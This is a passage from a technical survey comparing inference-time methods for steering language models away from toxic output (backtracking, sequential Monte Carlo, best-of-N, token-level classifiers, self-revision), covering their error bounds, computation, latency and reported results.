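They also show how small errors build up. If the scorer overrates one of two equally good tokens by a proportion ε at each of H steps, the distortion of the whole text grows roughly with ε × √H. With a 5% error, ε × √H is 0.22 for 20 tokens and 1 for 400, where the distortion can be severe. The problem is therefore much worse for a chatbot's long answer than for the continuations in the 2022 experiment.

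If the scores for finished texts are exact and those for partial texts are off by no more than a fixed factor, VGB's output approaches the correct distribution. But nobody has exact toxicity scores for finished texts. Without them, VGB still keeps errors in the partial scores from accumulating, but any error in the finished text's score remains. The proof also requires a number of moves that grows with the square of the text's length, not counting the reruns needed when a run stops on an unfinished text.

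### Several partial texts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo develops a group of partial texts side by side. After each step, the system gives every text a weight according to how its prospects have changed:

w = V(new prefix) / V(old prefix)

The system then draws a new group from the old one in proportion to the weights, so promising texts get copied and poor ones tend to disappear. If four texts have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the first two are copied 0.2 times each on average and the last two 1.8 times each. The system never edits the texts it keeps, but it can drop a bad opening if another text in the group began differently. After many rounds, the remaining texts often share the same first words, and the system can then no longer replace them.

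The weights for unfinished text require a forecast of its future toxicity, as does the exact token-by-token rule. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains a model to make these forecasts and includes toxicity among its test cases.

*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports a large advantage for sequential Monte Carlo over best-of-N in a stress test that steered a diffusion language model *towards* toxicity. This kind of model fills in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The tested model produced toxic text 0.3% of the time without steering, 2.2% with best-of-N and 25% with sequential Monte Carlo.

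Detoxification is easier for best-of-N than generating toxic text, the task here, because harmless drafts are usually common. Toxic drafts were so rare that a handful of complete drafts seldom included one. If 70% of drafts are harmless, a set of four will include at least one harmless draft 99% of the time. Sequential Monte Carlo should therefore have its main advantage over best-of-N after hostile prompts, when nearly every complete draft is toxic.

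### Computation, delay and live text

| Procedure | What the system scores | What it can still change | When a reader can see text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token gate | The prefix, sometimes with a candidate token | The next token | At once |
| Rejection sampling | Each finished draft | Everything after the prompt | After a draft passes |
| Best-of-N | N finished drafts | Which draft to return | After all N drafts |
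| Trained corrector | Nothing at run time | Any word of the draft | During the last rewrite |
| Self-revision | Nothing | Any word of the draft | During the last revision |
| Segment selection | The text up to the end of each segment | The current segment | After each segment |
| Backtracking | Every prefix it visits | Any earlier token, by deleting back to it | At the end |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Every partial text in the group | Which texts survive | Once all survivors share the same words |

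Correcting the whole sequence adds computation and delay, but not always in proportion. Best-of-8 generates eight times as much text, but the drafts can run in parallel, so a reader may wait little longer than for one. Rejection sampling usually needs less computation, but some prompts can take many drafts in a row. Self-revision rounds can't run in parallel because each one revises the previous output, and the model has more text to read each time.

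Few measured times are available. In a task where the model had to use a given set of words, Welleck and colleagues report 0.80 seconds for Self-Correct and 0.20 for GPT-2 alone. This fourfold increase is what one would expect from a draft and three rewrites. On Llama 3.1 8B, Saglam and Kalogerias's method took an average of 8.99 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.00 for RAD. The median was 3.25 seconds, so most prompts finished quickly and a few difficult ones took very long. On GPT-2 Large, each round of the search generates nine continuations, and prompts needed 3.17 rounds on average, or about 29 continuations.

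Token-level control also takes extra computation. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) identifies the need to score every candidate token at every step as a weakness of these methods. With 200 candidates per step, FUDGE needs 4,000 scores for a 20-token text, while best-of-8 needs eight scores but has to generate seven extra drafts. FUDGE may still take less computation if the language model is much larger than the classifier. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that keeping several partial texts and resampling them also adds overhead.

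The hardest drawback to avoid is that correcting the whole sequence conflicts with showing text as the model writes it, as most chatbots do. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the answer has 400 tokens. Whole-sequence correction leaves the screen blank for at least eight seconds. Choosing among parallel 16-token blocks delays the first words by only about a third of a second, but if an insult becomes clear only in a later block, the reader has already seen its beginning. Backtracking conflicts even more with showing text immediately, because any word on the screen might have to be deleted.

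### Comparisons at equal cost

A fair comparison of the three levels would use the same model, classifier and computing budget for each, and vary only how much text the system corrects at a time. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for toxicity.

The closest experiment, by Rohatgi and colleagues, used strings of balanced brackets. A small model received 16 brackets and had to complete the string with 16 more. The competing methods chose among candidate blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens, the last being the whole completion. The researchers allowed up to 32 candidates per block so that these methods could call the model as often as VGB, the backtracking method being tested. VGB reached a combination of accuracy and variety that no block method beat on both measures. But a program can check brackets with certainty, which is not possible for toxicity, and the experiment was designed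 to test backtracking, not to find the best block length.

Saglam and Kalogerias compare a sequence-level method with token-level ones on toxicity, at similar perplexity but very different running times. They omit an obvious alternative, best-of-N, which would spend the same computation on ordinary drafts and keep the least toxic. Best-of-N would have achieved little in their main test, because the sampling temperature was so low that repeated drafts would be nearly identical. In a second test at normal temperature, the sequence-level method cut GPT-2 Large's toxicity rate from 99.1% to zero, while RAD at its strongest setting cut it to 22.6%. However, each round of the sequence-level search now used 72 continuations, and best-of-N might also have done well with that budget.

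Results from separate studies suggest that whether a method corrects single tokens or whole sequences may matter less than the quality of the signal guiding it. Self-Correct, which rewrites whole continuations, reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability by 95%, from 52.0% to 2.6%, and raised perplexity by 4%. The token-by-token method in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*, which forecasts the rest of the text at each step but never checks a finished text, reduced it by 94%, from 25.4% to 1.5%, and raised perplexity by 17%. The two sets of scores aren't comparable in detail, and the studies didn't match the amount of computation used.
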